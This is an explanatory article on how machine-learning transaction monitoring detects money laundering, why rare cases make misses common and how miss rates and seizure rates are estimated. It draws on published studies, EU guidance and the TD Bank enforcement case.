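# Detecting money laundering with machine learning: missed cases and how reliability is judged

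## What does transaction monitoring do, and what counts as a miss?

Money laundering means processing criminal proceeds to disguise where they came from. A teaching module of the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), *Money-laundering* (2018), gives the example of a drug trafficker who buys a restaurant and mixes drug profits with its takings, so that it all looks like lawful income. The module divides the process into three stages. Placement brings the money into the financial system, often as cash. Layering moves it through a series of transactions, often across borders, until it is hard to trace back to the crime. Integration returns it to the criminal from a source that looks legitimate. UNODC notes in its overview of the subject that a real case may skip a stage, repeat one or merge two. For example, placement and layering happen in one step when "money mules" (people who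 let criminals use their accounts) pay in small amounts of drug cash and then transfer the money to a shell company as payment for services.

Banks look for money laundering because the law requires them to. The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) states in its *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026) that firms must continuously monitor and review their business relationships to detect unusual or suspicious transactions. Abbott Pugh (2026) reported in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* that the final guidelines came out on 2 December 2026. Fines for banks that fall short can reach hundreds of millions of euros, according to Tariq, Kaja and Hassani (2026) in *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling*. Jensen and Iosifidis (2022) point out in *Fighting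 Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* that, from a bank's perspective, practically any dealing with criminal proceeds counts as laundering, whatever the customer's intent and however simple the transaction.

### One payment, from execution to report

Transaction monitoring is the automated search of customers' payments for signs of laundering, followed by human review. For example, a café owner pays €4,000 in cash into a business account three times in one week, then transfers €11,500 to a trading company the café has never dealt with. The bank carries out the transfer. Dutch banks monitor payments afterwards, according to the Dutch Banking Association's August 2026 white paper, *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*. AMLA's draft guidelines also provided for checks before and during a payment, according to the law firm CMS in *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on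 ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*.

The monitoring system turns the account's recent history into numbers called features, such as the cash paid in over seven days or the share of incoming money that leaves again within two. A rule tests these numbers against a fixed condition, while a model combines them into a score, such as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the bank's threshold is 0.70, the café becomes an alert, a case that the system puts forward for review before any person has looked at it.

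An analyst now asks whether the behaviour has a plausible explanation. If the café ran a stall at a festival and spent the takings on a coffee machine, for example, the analyst closes the alert. If the analyst cannot reasonably exclude laundering, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives and analyses these reports. (Dutch banks will file "unusual activity reports" until July 2027, when the EU regulation changes the duty.) The FIU adds its own information and passes the case to law enforcement if it also finds it suspicious. The bank must not disclose the alert. Jensen and Iosifidis observe that the bank generally hears little about what happened to its report.

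### Rules and models

The Dutch Banking Association gives a simple example of a fixed rule, which generates an alert if a cash deposit exceeds €10,000. Such a rule is easy to understand, and an auditor can check it in minutes. But it tests only one aspect of behaviour against one number. The café's three deposits total €12,000, yet none triggers an alert. Splitting cash like this, known as structuring or smurfing, is among the best-documented typologies (recognised patterns of laundering). A bank can add a rule on weekly totals, which will flag the café but also many honest shopkeepers. Launderers can also adapt to any limit they know, and some limits are public. Banks in the United States, for example, must report every currency transaction over $10,000, whether or not anyone suspects laundering.

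A supervised model learns from past cases instead. The bank takes customers or alerts it has already reviewed, records their features, and labels each one with the outcome, such as "SAR filed" or "no SAR filed". Training then adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. Common choices are logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. The advantage of these models is that they can use combinations of features. A lot of cash is normal for a café, and so is a new supplier, but both in one week, with nearly all the money leaving at once, may be rare among legitimate customers. Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, built around 400 features from sums, averages and counts over periods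 from one day to two months, and kept about 100. The labels limit what a model can learn, because a SAR shows that a bank was suspicious but doesn't prove that a crime took place.

Anomaly detectors need no labels. They measure how far a customer's behaviour departs from that of a reference group. The isolation forest, a popular anomaly detector, repeatedly cuts the data at random values and counts how many cuts it takes to separate one customer from all the others. Unusual customers take fewer cuts to separate. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes supervised learning as the main method where labels exist, with anomaly detectors as a complement where labels are scarce or arrive late. Anomaly detectors also have some chance of catching a laundering method that nobody has seen before. But because they measure how unusual behaviour is, not whether it is criminal,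 they can flag someone who has just sold a house or inherited money and miss a launderer who copies an ordinary payroll. The Dutch Banking Association finds that anomaly detectors generally produce more false alarms than supervised models.

In a graph model, accounts are points and payments are arrows between them. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that many typologies are patterns across several accounts, which no single transaction can show. In a fan-out, one account pays many. In a cycle, the money returns to where it started. In a gather-scatter pattern, many accounts pay into one, which then pays many others. Some systems feed the graph into a neural network that describes each account partly by its neighbours. Dutch banks mostly use graphs in a simpler way, to compute extra features for an ordinary model. For example,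 Eddin and colleagues counted each account's counterparties and ran 50 random walks from each account along its payments to measure how often, and how soon, a walk reached an account already known to be illicit. A bank can draw this graph only from the payments it sees, so a cycle that closes at another bank looks like an open chain.

### Two places for a model

A model can generate alerts itself by scoring every customer within its scope and sending those above a threshold to analysts. Some banks use one general model for all laundering risks, while others use several smaller models, each for a single risk such as structuring. According to the Dutch Banking Association, a general model detects combinations of risks, but it is harder to tell whether it covers each of them.

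The alternative is a triage model, which scores only the alerts raised by the rules. It either ranks those alerts for the analysts or closes the low-scoring ones without review. This is the easier change for a bank to make, since the rules stay in place and years of reviewed alerts supply the labels. But a triage model cannot recover anything that the rules missed. Eddin and colleagues report that theirs could remove 80% of a real bank's false alarms while keeping over 90% of the true cases, but that 90% is a share of the cases the rules had flagged. If the rules flag 50 launderers out of 100, a triage model that keeps 90% of them leaves 45, which is 45% of all the launderers.

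### The four outcomes of a decision

Each decision about whether to alert has four possible outcomes. The example below uses invented numbers for a bank with 100,000 customers, 100 of whom launder money, and a system that raises 1,000 alerts.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Customer launders money | 40 hits (true positives) | 60 misses (false negatives) |
| Customer is legitimate | 960 false alarms (false positives) | 98,940 correctly left alone (true negatives) |

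Prevalence is the share of all cases that are illicit, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of illicit cases that the system flags: 40 / (40 + 60), or 40%. The miss rate is the share it does not flag, 60%. Precision is the share of alerts that are illicit: 40 / (40 + 960), or 4%. In practice, banks count an alert as correct if it was worth investigating, which is a lower standard than proven laundering.

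The table in this example shows that the system misses most of the 100 launderers, even though it raises sixteen false alarms for every miss. The share missed is measured against the number of launderers, so it can be high however many false alarms there are. A bank that hears only about its false alarms can easily conclude that its system is too sensitive.

The threshold determines how many cases fall in each column. Suppose the bank lowers it until the system raises 2,000 alerts and catches 55 launderers. Recall rises to 55%, precision falls to 2.75%, and the analysts have twice the work. The number of alerts they can review, called the alert budget, therefore strongly influences where the bank sets the threshold, however good the model is.

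### Several kinds of miss

The table puts all 60 misses in one cell, although a launderer can escape at several points and the remedies have little in common.

The system may never have examined the payment, either because the payment went through another bank or a product the system does not cover, or because a preliminary filter removed it. Such filters are common because scoring everything takes a lot of computation, but they can remove many laundering accounts. *DOiT* (Hong, Lim and Kim, 2026) applied a filter based on transfer size, speed, turnover and number of counterparties to two simulated datasets. It kept 284 of 288 laundering accounts in one, but only 448 of 1,213 (36.9%) in the other. The remaining 765 were never ranked by the first scoring model, so a better model at that stage would not have caught them.

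A miss can also occur when the system examines a case but scores it too low, and most research measures this kind of miss. If the threshold is 0.70, the system could catch a launderer scored at 0.69 by raising slightly more alerts, but catching one scored at 0.02 would require a model with different features or better training examples.

A third possibility is that the system raised the alert, but an analyst wrongly closed it or a triage model did so before any analyst saw it. According to CMS's summary, AMLA's draft would allow automatic closure only where the automated analysis finds no sign of suspicion or other material risk. Dutch banks run random checks on automatic closures. When an analyst wrongly closes an alert, the bank records it as a false alarm, so the detector's measured precision falls even though the alert was correct, and the statistics don't show the miss.

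Finally, the report may come too late. Monitoring after the event always involves a delay, and escalation, review and filing lengthen it. Eddin and colleagues tested their model with delays of 1 to 30 days before the result of a case was known. The four-outcome table does not record time, so a SAR filed after the money has left the country counts as a hit. Whether it should depends on the purpose of the report, because a late one can still help investigators map a network but will not help anyone freeze the funds.

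Recall computed from a model's scores on a test set measures only misses caused by scores that were too low. It does not account for activity outside the system's scope, alerts that were wrongly closed, or delays.

### Payments, accounts, customers or schemes

The miss rate also depends on what is counted. For example, a scheme might consist of 20 payments among eight accounts that belong to five customers. If the system flags one payment, between accounts of two different customers, it misses 19 of the 20 payments (95%). If both ends of the flagged payment count as found, it misses six of the eight accounts (75%) and three of the five customers (60%). Counted by scheme, it misses nothing. Counting by scheme makes the system look best, and can also be the most relevant measure, provided that the analyst follows the money from the flagged payment to the other 19. If the analyst looks only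 at that payment and closes the alert, the scheme goes undetected.

Researchers often have to convert labels for transactions into labels for accounts. Eddin and colleagues wanted alerts on accounts, so they marked an account as suspicious on any day when it took part in a suspicious transaction. Hong and colleagues likewise counted both accounts in a flagged transfer as positive. This convention is practical, but it can label a counterparty who had no part in the crime as suspicious. Laundering accounts also make ordinary payments, as the simulated data in *AMLgentex* (2025) illustrate, so a system can flag the right account because of its rent and grocery payments without identifying any illicit ones.

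These differences change whom the analysts investigate. In *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?*, Malik (2026) trained one model to score Bitcoin transactions and another to score Bitcoin addresses, converted the transaction scores into address scores, and took the top 1% of addresses from each. The two lists shared on average a little over half their addresses when Malik compared them within each of ten time periods, and about a sixth when he pooled the periods. The lists still differed when the address model was given all the transaction features. Its list then yielded 4.3 confirmed illicit addresses per 100 reviews, against 30.2 for the list built from transactions. The size of the gap may not carry over to banks, because the study used one dataset and about two thirds of the addresses in the test period have no known status.

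Hong and colleagues also found, in simulated bank data, that a model can be better at tracing suspicious transfers but worse at finding laundering accounts. On one dataset, graph neural networks ranked suspicious transfers better than the model that had first selected the accounts. When the researchers used the same networks to reorder the accounts for review, the first 100 contained six to eight fewer laundering accounts than before. Reordering helped when the initial selection was weaker, so the result does not show that graph models are generally worse at ranking accounts. Still, a good score for tracing money is poor evidence of a low miss rate for accounts.

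Misses can also be measured by the amount of money involved. Tariq and colleagues give an example of a small scheme in which four accounts, A, C, E and F, handle funds that end up mostly in account B, with a little going to D. One detector finds every account except B, so its recall by account is 83%. Another finds only A, B and F, for a recall of 50%. When each account is weighted by the money that passed through it, the first detector's recall is 68% and the second's is 84%, because B alone received €10,000 of the €11,000 that A paid out. A bank that compared the detectors by counting accounts would choose the one that missed the main destination of the money.

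## Why does rarity make misses so common?

Honest customers outnumber launderers so heavily that even a small error rate among them can produce more alerts than a bank's analysts can review. The bank then has to raise the threshold for an alert, so it misses more launderers. Rarity also makes models harder to train, because they have few examples of laundering to learn from.

### Precision depends on prevalence

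Suppose a bank has N accounts, of which a share p (the prevalence) is illicit. With recall R, the system flags pRN illicit accounts. It also flags a share F of the legitimate accounts, known as the false-alarm rate, which adds (1 − p)FN false alarms. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives precision, and N cancels out:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

In an invented example, a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are illicit, so p is 0.1%. Its detection system has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The system flags 800 illicit accounts, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate ones, so precision is only 7.4% (800 of 10,790 alerts). If half of the accounts were illicit, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 98.8%.

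If the analysts can review only 2,000 alerts, the bank raises the threshold, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.15% and recall to 50%. Precision rises to 25%, but the system now misses 500 launderers instead of 200. The table also shows both thresholds for a bank where laundering is ten times rarer.

| Launderers per million accounts | Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
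| 1,000 | Low (R = 80%, F = 1%) | 800 | 200 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | High (R = 50%, F = 0.15%) | 500 | 500 | about 1,500 | 25% |
| 100 | Low (R = 80%, F = 1%) | 80 | 20 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 100 | High (R = 50%, F = 0.15%) | 50 | 50 | about 1,500 | 3.2% |

False alarms outnumber misses in every row. But as the threshold rises to meet the alert budget, the share of laundering that the system misses grows from 20% to 50%. A tighter budget would increase it further.

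At a given threshold, both banks miss the same share of launderers and differ only in precision. With only 100 launderers, the bank would need a false-alarm rate of 0.015%, a tenth of the previous rate, to keep 25% precision and 50% recall. If its model cannot separate launderers from other customers that well, the bank has to accept either lower precision or more misses.

Misses can also outnumber false alarms. Precision and recall both have the number of hits as their numerator, so there are more misses than false alarms exactly when recall is lower than precision. This happens when the threshold is very high.

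### What a limited number of reviews does to recall

In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) trained a gradient-boosting model on simulated transactions and tested it on the latest 1,425,678, of which about 1,697 (0.12%) were laundering. They compared it with simple rules that flagged very large transactions and transactions between banks in different locations.

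| Method | Alerts | Laundering caught | Share missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 152,464 | 525 | 69.1% | 0.3% |
| Model, top 5% of scores | about 71,300 | about 580 | 65.8% | 0.8% |
| Model, top 1% of scores | about 14,300 | about 236 | 86.1% | 1.7% |
| Model, strict threshold | 72 | 64 | 96.2% | 88.9% |

The model ranks transactions better than the rules do, since flagging its top 5% catches more laundering with fewer than half as many alerts. But this still misses about two thirds of the laundering. Nahimana and Gaba chose the strict threshold so that about 90% of alerts would be correct. At that threshold, the model raises only 8 false alarms but misses 1,633 illicit transactions.

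Catching more laundering would take a lot of staff. Nahimana and Gaba assume, for illustration, that an alert takes 20 minutes to review and that an analyst has six productive hours a day. For a provider with 5 million transactions a day, the strict threshold would produce about 255 alerts a day and occupy 14 analysts. Reviewing the top 1% of transactions would take nearly 2,800 analysts and still miss 86% of the laundering. These results come from one simulated dataset and a single training run, so a real provider's figures could be very different.

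Zheng, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data*, also used simulated data and limited how many transactions a system could freeze. Without a limit, a system with a fixed threshold missed 54.79% of illicit transactions. When it could freeze at most 1% of all transactions, it missed 81.20%, and the share of illicit money it stopped fell from 49.41% to 10.88%.

### Why a model trained on rare cases flags so little

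Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For an account with score s, the loss is −log(s) if the account is illicit and −log(1 − s) if it is legitimate, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

Suppose all 1,000,000 accounts in the example start with a score of 0.5. Each adds the same amount to the loss, so 99.9% of the total comes from legitimate accounts. Lowering every score is the quickest way to reduce the loss, and this keeps working until the average score is about 0.001, the prevalence of laundering. A model that learned nothing else would classify 99.9% of accounts correctly at a threshold of 0.5 and catch no launderers.

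Even a model that has found useful features will rarely give a score above 0.5. Suppose its scores are well calibrated, so that about 9% of accounts with a score of 0.09 are illicit. The odds that an account is illicit start at 1 to 999. If an account's behaviour is 100 times as common among launderers as among honest customers, the odds rise to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. A threshold of 0.5, the default in much machine-learning software, would not flag this account. It would still be worth an analyst's time, because the average alert in the first row of the invented example has a lower chance of being correct, 7.4%.

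The simplest remedy is a lower threshold. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) treats its benefits as well established, citing a test on 138 drug-discovery datasets in which most models improved. It also cites *Balancing the Scales* (2024), which found that tuning the threshold helped more consistently than class weights or artificial extra examples. However, *Balancing the Scales* tried only thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a calibrated score of 0.05 is 50 times the average score, so a bank may have to try much lower thresholds.

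An experiment with the BlazingAML system shows how many cases a very cautious model can miss. In *Blazing AML*, Ye, Laxman and colleagues (2026) counted how often each transaction took part in patterns such as cycles, fans and scatter-gather, where one account pays many others, which then all pay into a single account. They added these counts to the features of a gradient-boosting model, trained it on the first 80% of about 5 million simulated transactions, and tested it on the last 20%.

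| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Laundering | 558 | 1,239 |
| Legitimate | 31 | 1,013,841 |

Precision is 94.7% and recall is 31.1%, so misses outnumber false alarms by 40 to 1. The model classifies 99.87% of transactions correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would reach 99.82%. For this reason Ye and colleagues prefer the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is about 47% here. They do not say how they set the threshold. The model raises only one false alarm for every 18 correct alerts, so a bank could lower the threshold considerably before the alerts became unproductive.

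Lowering the threshold does little to catch launderers who score no higher than honest customers. Such cases are more likely when the model has few examples to learn from because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a small number of labelled cases cannot represent the variety of real schemes. Suppose a bank has 200 confirmed cases spread over 17 typologies, the same number of typologies as in Nahimana and Gaba's data. Each typology would have fewer than 12 cases on average, and some would have only two or three. With so few, a model can hardly tell a typical feature of the scheme from a coincidence.

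Pattern counts can partly make up for the shortage of laundering examples, since they describe schemes that the model would otherwise have to learn from those examples. On the same simulated data, Ye and colleagues obtained an F1 score of 11.1% from basic transaction details and 46.6% after adding all the pattern counts.

Ye and colleagues also found much higher F1 scores in datasets with more laundering. Scores were 46.6% to 58.1% in three "high-illicit" datasets and 17.8% to 21.4% in three "low-illicit" ones. They attribute the gap to the larger number of examples. That may be part of the reason, but lower prevalence also reduces precision, and therefore F1, even if the model separates laundering from legitimate transactions equally well. More data also did not always help, since the largest low-illicit dataset has 25 times as many transactions as the smallest but a slightly lower F1 score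 (17.8% compared with 18.4%).

### Class weights, downsampling and focal loss

Besides lowering the threshold, a bank can make laundering count for more in training. Class weighting does this by multiplying the loss on each illicit case by a fixed number. A common choice is the ratio of legitimate to illicit cases, 999 in the example, which gives the two groups equal total weight. For an ideal model, this is the same as adding 998 copies of every illicit case, and it raises the odds implied by each score 999-fold. The account with a 9% chance of being illicit now gets a score of 0.99. At a threshold of 0.5, recall rises and precision falls. But the accounts stay in the same order, so the bank could have raised the same alerts by setting the original model's threshold at 0.001.

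With limited data, weighting can change the ranking too. In Nahimana and Gaba's test, weighting improved the ranking as measured by PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall at all thresholds. A random ranking scores about the prevalence and a perfect one scores 1. When they removed the class weights, PR-AUC fell from 0.047 to 0.029, and recall at about 90% precision fell from 3.8% to 1.9%.

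Downsampling removes legitimate cases from the training data. If the bank keeps 20 for each launderer, 20,000 of the 999,000 remain, and prevalence in the training data rises from 0.1% to 4.8%. Training becomes much faster, but the scores are again too high, because random removal multiplies the odds by 999/20, or about 50. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a true probability of 2%. As with weighting, recall rises and precision falls if the threshold stays the same. The bank can correct the scores by dividing the odds by 50, but the training data still lacks most of the original examples of unusual but honest behaviour.

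Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the damage to calibration on five small public datasets, none of them about laundering. Downsampling to equal numbers of both classes raised the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.052 to 0.186. PR-AUC fell from 0.606 to 0.585, but F1 rose from 0.530 to 0.555, so a developer who looked only at F1 would conclude that downsampling had helped. The gap grew most, from 0.008 to 0.395, on a dataset with only 34 positive cases, where downsampling left about 50 training examples. Class weights raised the average gap only to 0.058. One likely reason is that Liu's random forests grew each tree until its leaves held a single class, which left the weights little to change.

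Scores that are too high do no harm if the bank only reviews the 2,000 highest, but they matter if it treats them as probabilities, for example to weigh the cost of a miss against the cost of a review. The bank can then recalibrate the model by fitting a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies, using cases that were kept out of training and in which laundering is as rare as it is in practice. Platt scaling, a popular method, fits an S-shaped curve. But Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn that it may be suitable after downsampling only if it would also have worked on a model trained on the full data.

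Researchers often overlook this problem. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews work on SMOTE, a method that creates artificial minority cases by interpolating between real ones. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review reports a measure of calibration. The review also describes a study of logistic regression in which moving the threshold improved the balance between the two kinds of error as much as downsampling, duplicating minority cases or SMOTE did.

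Focal loss concentrates training on difficult cases by reducing the influence of those the model already classifies well. It multiplies the cross-entropy of an illicit case by (1 − s)^γ and that of a legitimate case by s^γ, where s is the model's score and γ is a positive number, often 2. With γ = 2, a legitimate account with a score of 0.01 counts for one ten-thousandth of its normal loss, while one with a score of 0.6 counts for 36%. A second parameter, α, works as an ordinary class weight. Focal loss can also distort calibration. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that the scores that minimise this loss are generally not the true probabilities, and can be too high or too low.

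Zheng and colleagues tested focal loss by training the same system twice on a subset of 1.4 million simulated transactions, once with cross-entropy and once with focal loss. They then ran a larger test on 5 million transactions, about 0.08% of them illicit, with 20% available for training. This test compared a baseline graph neural network with a new system, and both used focal loss. The new system combined a graph network with federated learning, in which banks train a shared model without pooling their payments, and with downsampling to 20 legitimate transactions per illicit one.

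| Transactions | System | Illicit missed | Legitimate flagged | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million | New system, cross-entropy | 58.28% | 0.56% | 0.617 | 0.980 |
| 1.4 million | New system, focal loss | 5.53% | 6.02% | 0.612 | 0.981 |
| 5 million | Baseline, focal loss | 62.96% | 0.33% | 0.322 | 0.965 |
| 5 million | New system, focal loss and downsampling | 23.13% | 6.79% | 0.328 | 0.959 |

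ROC-AUC is the probability that a random illicit transaction scores higher than a random legitimate one. All figures are averages over seven country networks.

In the larger test, the new system missed far fewer illicit transactions but flagged about twenty times as many legitimate ones. If 0.08% of transactions were illicit, it would catch roughly 320 more of them per million transactions and raise about 64,500 more false alarms, or about 200 for each extra one caught. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, would fall from about 8% to 0.9%.

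The ranking hardly improved. PR-AUC rose in four countries and fell in three, while ROC-AUC fell slightly in all seven. Most of the drop in misses therefore seems to come from a lower threshold, and the baseline might have caught many of the same transactions if it had raised as many alerts. The test on 1.4 million transactions supports this interpretation, because focal loss cut misses by a factor of ten, raised false alarms by about the same factor, and left both measures of ranking almost unchanged. Zheng and colleagues would have to compare the new system with the baseline at the same number of alerts to find out whether it detects more laundering.

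## How much laundering goes undetected, and where in the process is it lost?

Unlike a simulated dataset, a real bank has no complete list of its illicit transactions. The best-known real-world figure is therefore the money that authorities seize divided by an estimate of what criminals earn or launder. The usual conclusion is that authorities intercept less than 1% of this money.

### The origin of "less than 1%"

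*Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), a UNODC research report, combined earlier studies and estimated that crime earned about $2.1 trillion worldwide in 2009, or 3.6% of global GDP. It estimated that $1.6 trillion of this, or 2.7% of GDP, was available for laundering through the financial system. That share was within the 2% to 5% range proposed by the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1998.

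The report took the amount seized from US State Department data, which showed about $3.1 billion in seizures connected with money laundering. That is about 0.2% of $1.6 trillion, and the report describes the rate as "much less than 1% (probably around 0.2%)". The preface shortened this to less than 1%.

Pietschmann and Walker estimated that $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion was available for laundering. Across that range, the seizure rate varies only from 0.26% to 0.13%. They warned that no method of estimating laundering counts as a gold standard, and that including tax and customs offences would raise the total. The seizure figure is also incomplete. It covers 38 of the 62 countries analysed, and more than 80% of the money seized came from North America. Still, seizures would have needed to total $16 billion, about five times the recorded amount, for the rate to reach 1%.

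### Later estimates

Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) estimated higher rates, with authorities freezing 2.2% of criminal proceeds and finally confiscating 1.1%. Europol, the EU's police agency, asked the national offices that trace criminal assets how much their countries had frozen and confiscated between 2010 and 2014. Twenty-one offices supplied figures for frozen assets and 15 for confiscated ones. The average country froze €96.3 million a year, or 0.018% of GDP. To estimate the frozen share, Europol assumed that the same percentage of GDP applied across the EU, which gave €2.4 billion a year, and divided this by €110 billion, the research institute Transcrime's estimate of the annual revenue of illicit markets in the EU.

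The average leaves out the highest and lowest replies for each year. The highest reply ranged from €4.4 billion to €9.1 billion, or 4% to 8% of the €110 billion, so a single office reported more than Europol's estimate for the whole EU. Europol may have had good reason to exclude that reply, since countries value assets in different ways, but a rate that can triple or quadruple because of one reply is very uncertain. The confiscation rate has a further problem because a court may confiscate an asset three to six years after the police froze it, so the two totals describe different cases.

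Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, argued that anti-money-laundering policy has an impact of less than 0.1% on criminal finances. According to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money a year, while compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion. The amount intercepted is almost the same as in the UNODC report, so Pol's rate is lower mainly because the estimate of criminal money is nearly twice as large. Pol acknowledged that the data are poorly validated and the findings "cannot be definitive", but considered the gap between the policy's aims and its results too large to blame on banks alone.

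The newest official estimate, from January 2026, is that organised crime in the EU earns at least €139 billion a year and that the confiscation rate is below 2%. Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* attributes these figures to a working paper by the Cypriot presidency of the EU Council.

| Estimate | Criminal money per year | Amount taken | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
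| Pietschmann and Walker, world | $1.6 trillion available for laundering | $3.1 billion seized | 0.2% |
| Europol, EU | €110 billion in revenue | €2.4 billion frozen | 2.2% |
| Europol, EU | €110 billion in revenue | €1.2 billion confiscated | 1.1% |
| Pol, world | $3 trillion in criminal funds | about $3 billion intercepted | 0.1% |
| Cypriot presidency, EU | at least €139 billion in income | – | below 2% |

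The European rates are about ten times as high as the global ones, but much of the difference comes from the estimates of criminal proceeds. Transcrime's €110 billion is 0.9% of EU GDP, while UNODC put criminal proceeds at 3.6% of global GDP. If proceeds in the EU were also 3.6% of GDP, the €2.4 billion frozen would be 0.5% of them. The counts of seized money also differ. Europol counted frozen criminal assets in general, whereas UNODC counted only seizures linked to laundering. UNODC's total includes less than $620 million from all countries outside North America, far below Europol's estimate for the EU alone.

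Estimates of criminal money still vary widely. UNDP's *Barriers to Action* (2025) cites estimates of annual illicit financial flows from $150 billion to $15 trillion. These cover money that crosses borders and use several definitions, so not all of them are estimates of laundering. Dividing UNODC's $3.1 billion by the low and high estimates gives 2% and 0.02%. Even for a single market, the range can be wide. UNODC's *Research Brief on Transnational Organized Crime* (2026) puts 2023 losses from online scams aimed at victims in East and Southeast Asia at between $18 billion and $37 billion.

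Many recent statements repeat old numbers. Skingsley (2025), head of the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, said in the speech *Working together to ensure financial integrity* that authorities intercept less than 1% of dirty money, citing a UNODC factsheet from 2014. El Khoury (2026) still used the range of 2% to 5% of GDP in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, an article in the IMF's magazine. Castanheiro (2026) gave a newer total of $4.4 trillion a year for illicit activity in *Illicit Flows are Compounding Faster than the Global Economy*, a post on Verafin's company blog. Verafin sells software for detecting financial crime, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure.

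### Why a seizure rate is not a detection rate

A bank can detect laundering without anyone seizing the money. The police may lack the staff to follow up the bank's report, or the money may have left the country before the report arrived. Authorities also seize money that no bank flagged, such as cash they find in a car. Some criminal income never reaches a monitoring system, because criminals spend it or put it straight into the next crime. Pietschmann and Walker estimated that 92% of wholesale cocaine profits were available for laundering, but only 46% of retail profits.

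In a hypothetical example, criminals move €100 million through a country's banks. The banks flag €60 million of it and the police freeze €1 million, so the banks' recall by value is 60% but the seizure rate is only 1%. If the banks flagged €10 million and the police still froze €1 million, recall would fall to 10% and the seizure rate would still be 1%. None of the figures in the table is therefore a miss rate for a model, or even for transaction monitoring as a whole.

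### From alerts to investigations

Data on alerts and reports reflect banks' work more directly. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept records of contacts from law enforcement, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry. If that share applied to all the SARs, about 26,000 would have prompted an inquiry, or one for every 625 alerts.

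Most of the alerts that did not lead to a SAR were presumably false alarms that analysts were right to close. But if analysts had wrongly closed even 1% of these 15.4 million alerts, they would have dismissed about 154,000 that deserved a report, equal to almost a quarter of the number of SARs they filed. The actual error rate cannot be determined from the survey.

TD Bank, a large US bank, is an example of laundering missed after an alert. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank admitted when it pleaded guilty in October 2024, describes an earlier case involving a Ponzi scheme run by a Florida lawyer. The monitoring system had raised numerous alerts, but the bank failed to report about $900 million of suspicious activity in time. US authorities fined it $37.5 million in 2013 and blamed poor staff training, among other failings. From 2016 to 2019 the bank again had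 large backlogs of alerts and cases. The *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the US FIU, attributes these backlogs to understaffing.

Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that authorities in the EU further investigated only about 10% of the suspicious transaction reports filed. However, a report can be useful without leading to its own investigation. Investigators can search a database of reports for a suspect's name, usually without the bank hearing about it. A 2020 US Government Accountability Office survey of six federal law enforcement agencies found that about 72% of their staff had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This figure is a share of staff and includes use of routine reports of large cash transactions, whereas the 4% in the bank survey is a share of SARs. The two results are compatible, and they show that follow-up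 inquiries are a poor measure of how much investigators use SARs.

### TD Bank: trillions of dollars outside the system

The case in which TD Bank pleaded guilty shows how much activity can bypass monitoring. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank's automated system did not examine 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, or 92% of the bank's transactions by number and 74% by value. The system excluded most cheques, all transfers between accounts within the bank, and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), the US network for wages, bills and other routine transfers.

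The $18.3 trillion measures unmonitored activity, most of which was probably legitimate. According to FinCEN, TD Bank failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions, and the Department of Justice found that three networks had moved at least $671 million in suspected criminal proceeds through the bank. Both totals include only what investigators found.

TD Bank began to limit what it monitored as early as 2008. It added no new detection rules, which banks call scenarios, from 2014 to late 2022, and it removed at least nine. In 2011 it switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, but left them off until late 2022. As a result, two of the networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars without triggering alerts from those scenarios.

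Some payments entered the system but had almost no chance of triggering an alert. In 2020 the bank added Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. These were set to flag customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank capped a customer's Zelle payments at $10,000 over 30 days, so the scenarios were set to flag activity that, in the Department of Justice's words, "effectively could not occur through Zelle". The bank told its supervisor in 2021 that it was monitoring Zelle with these scenarios.

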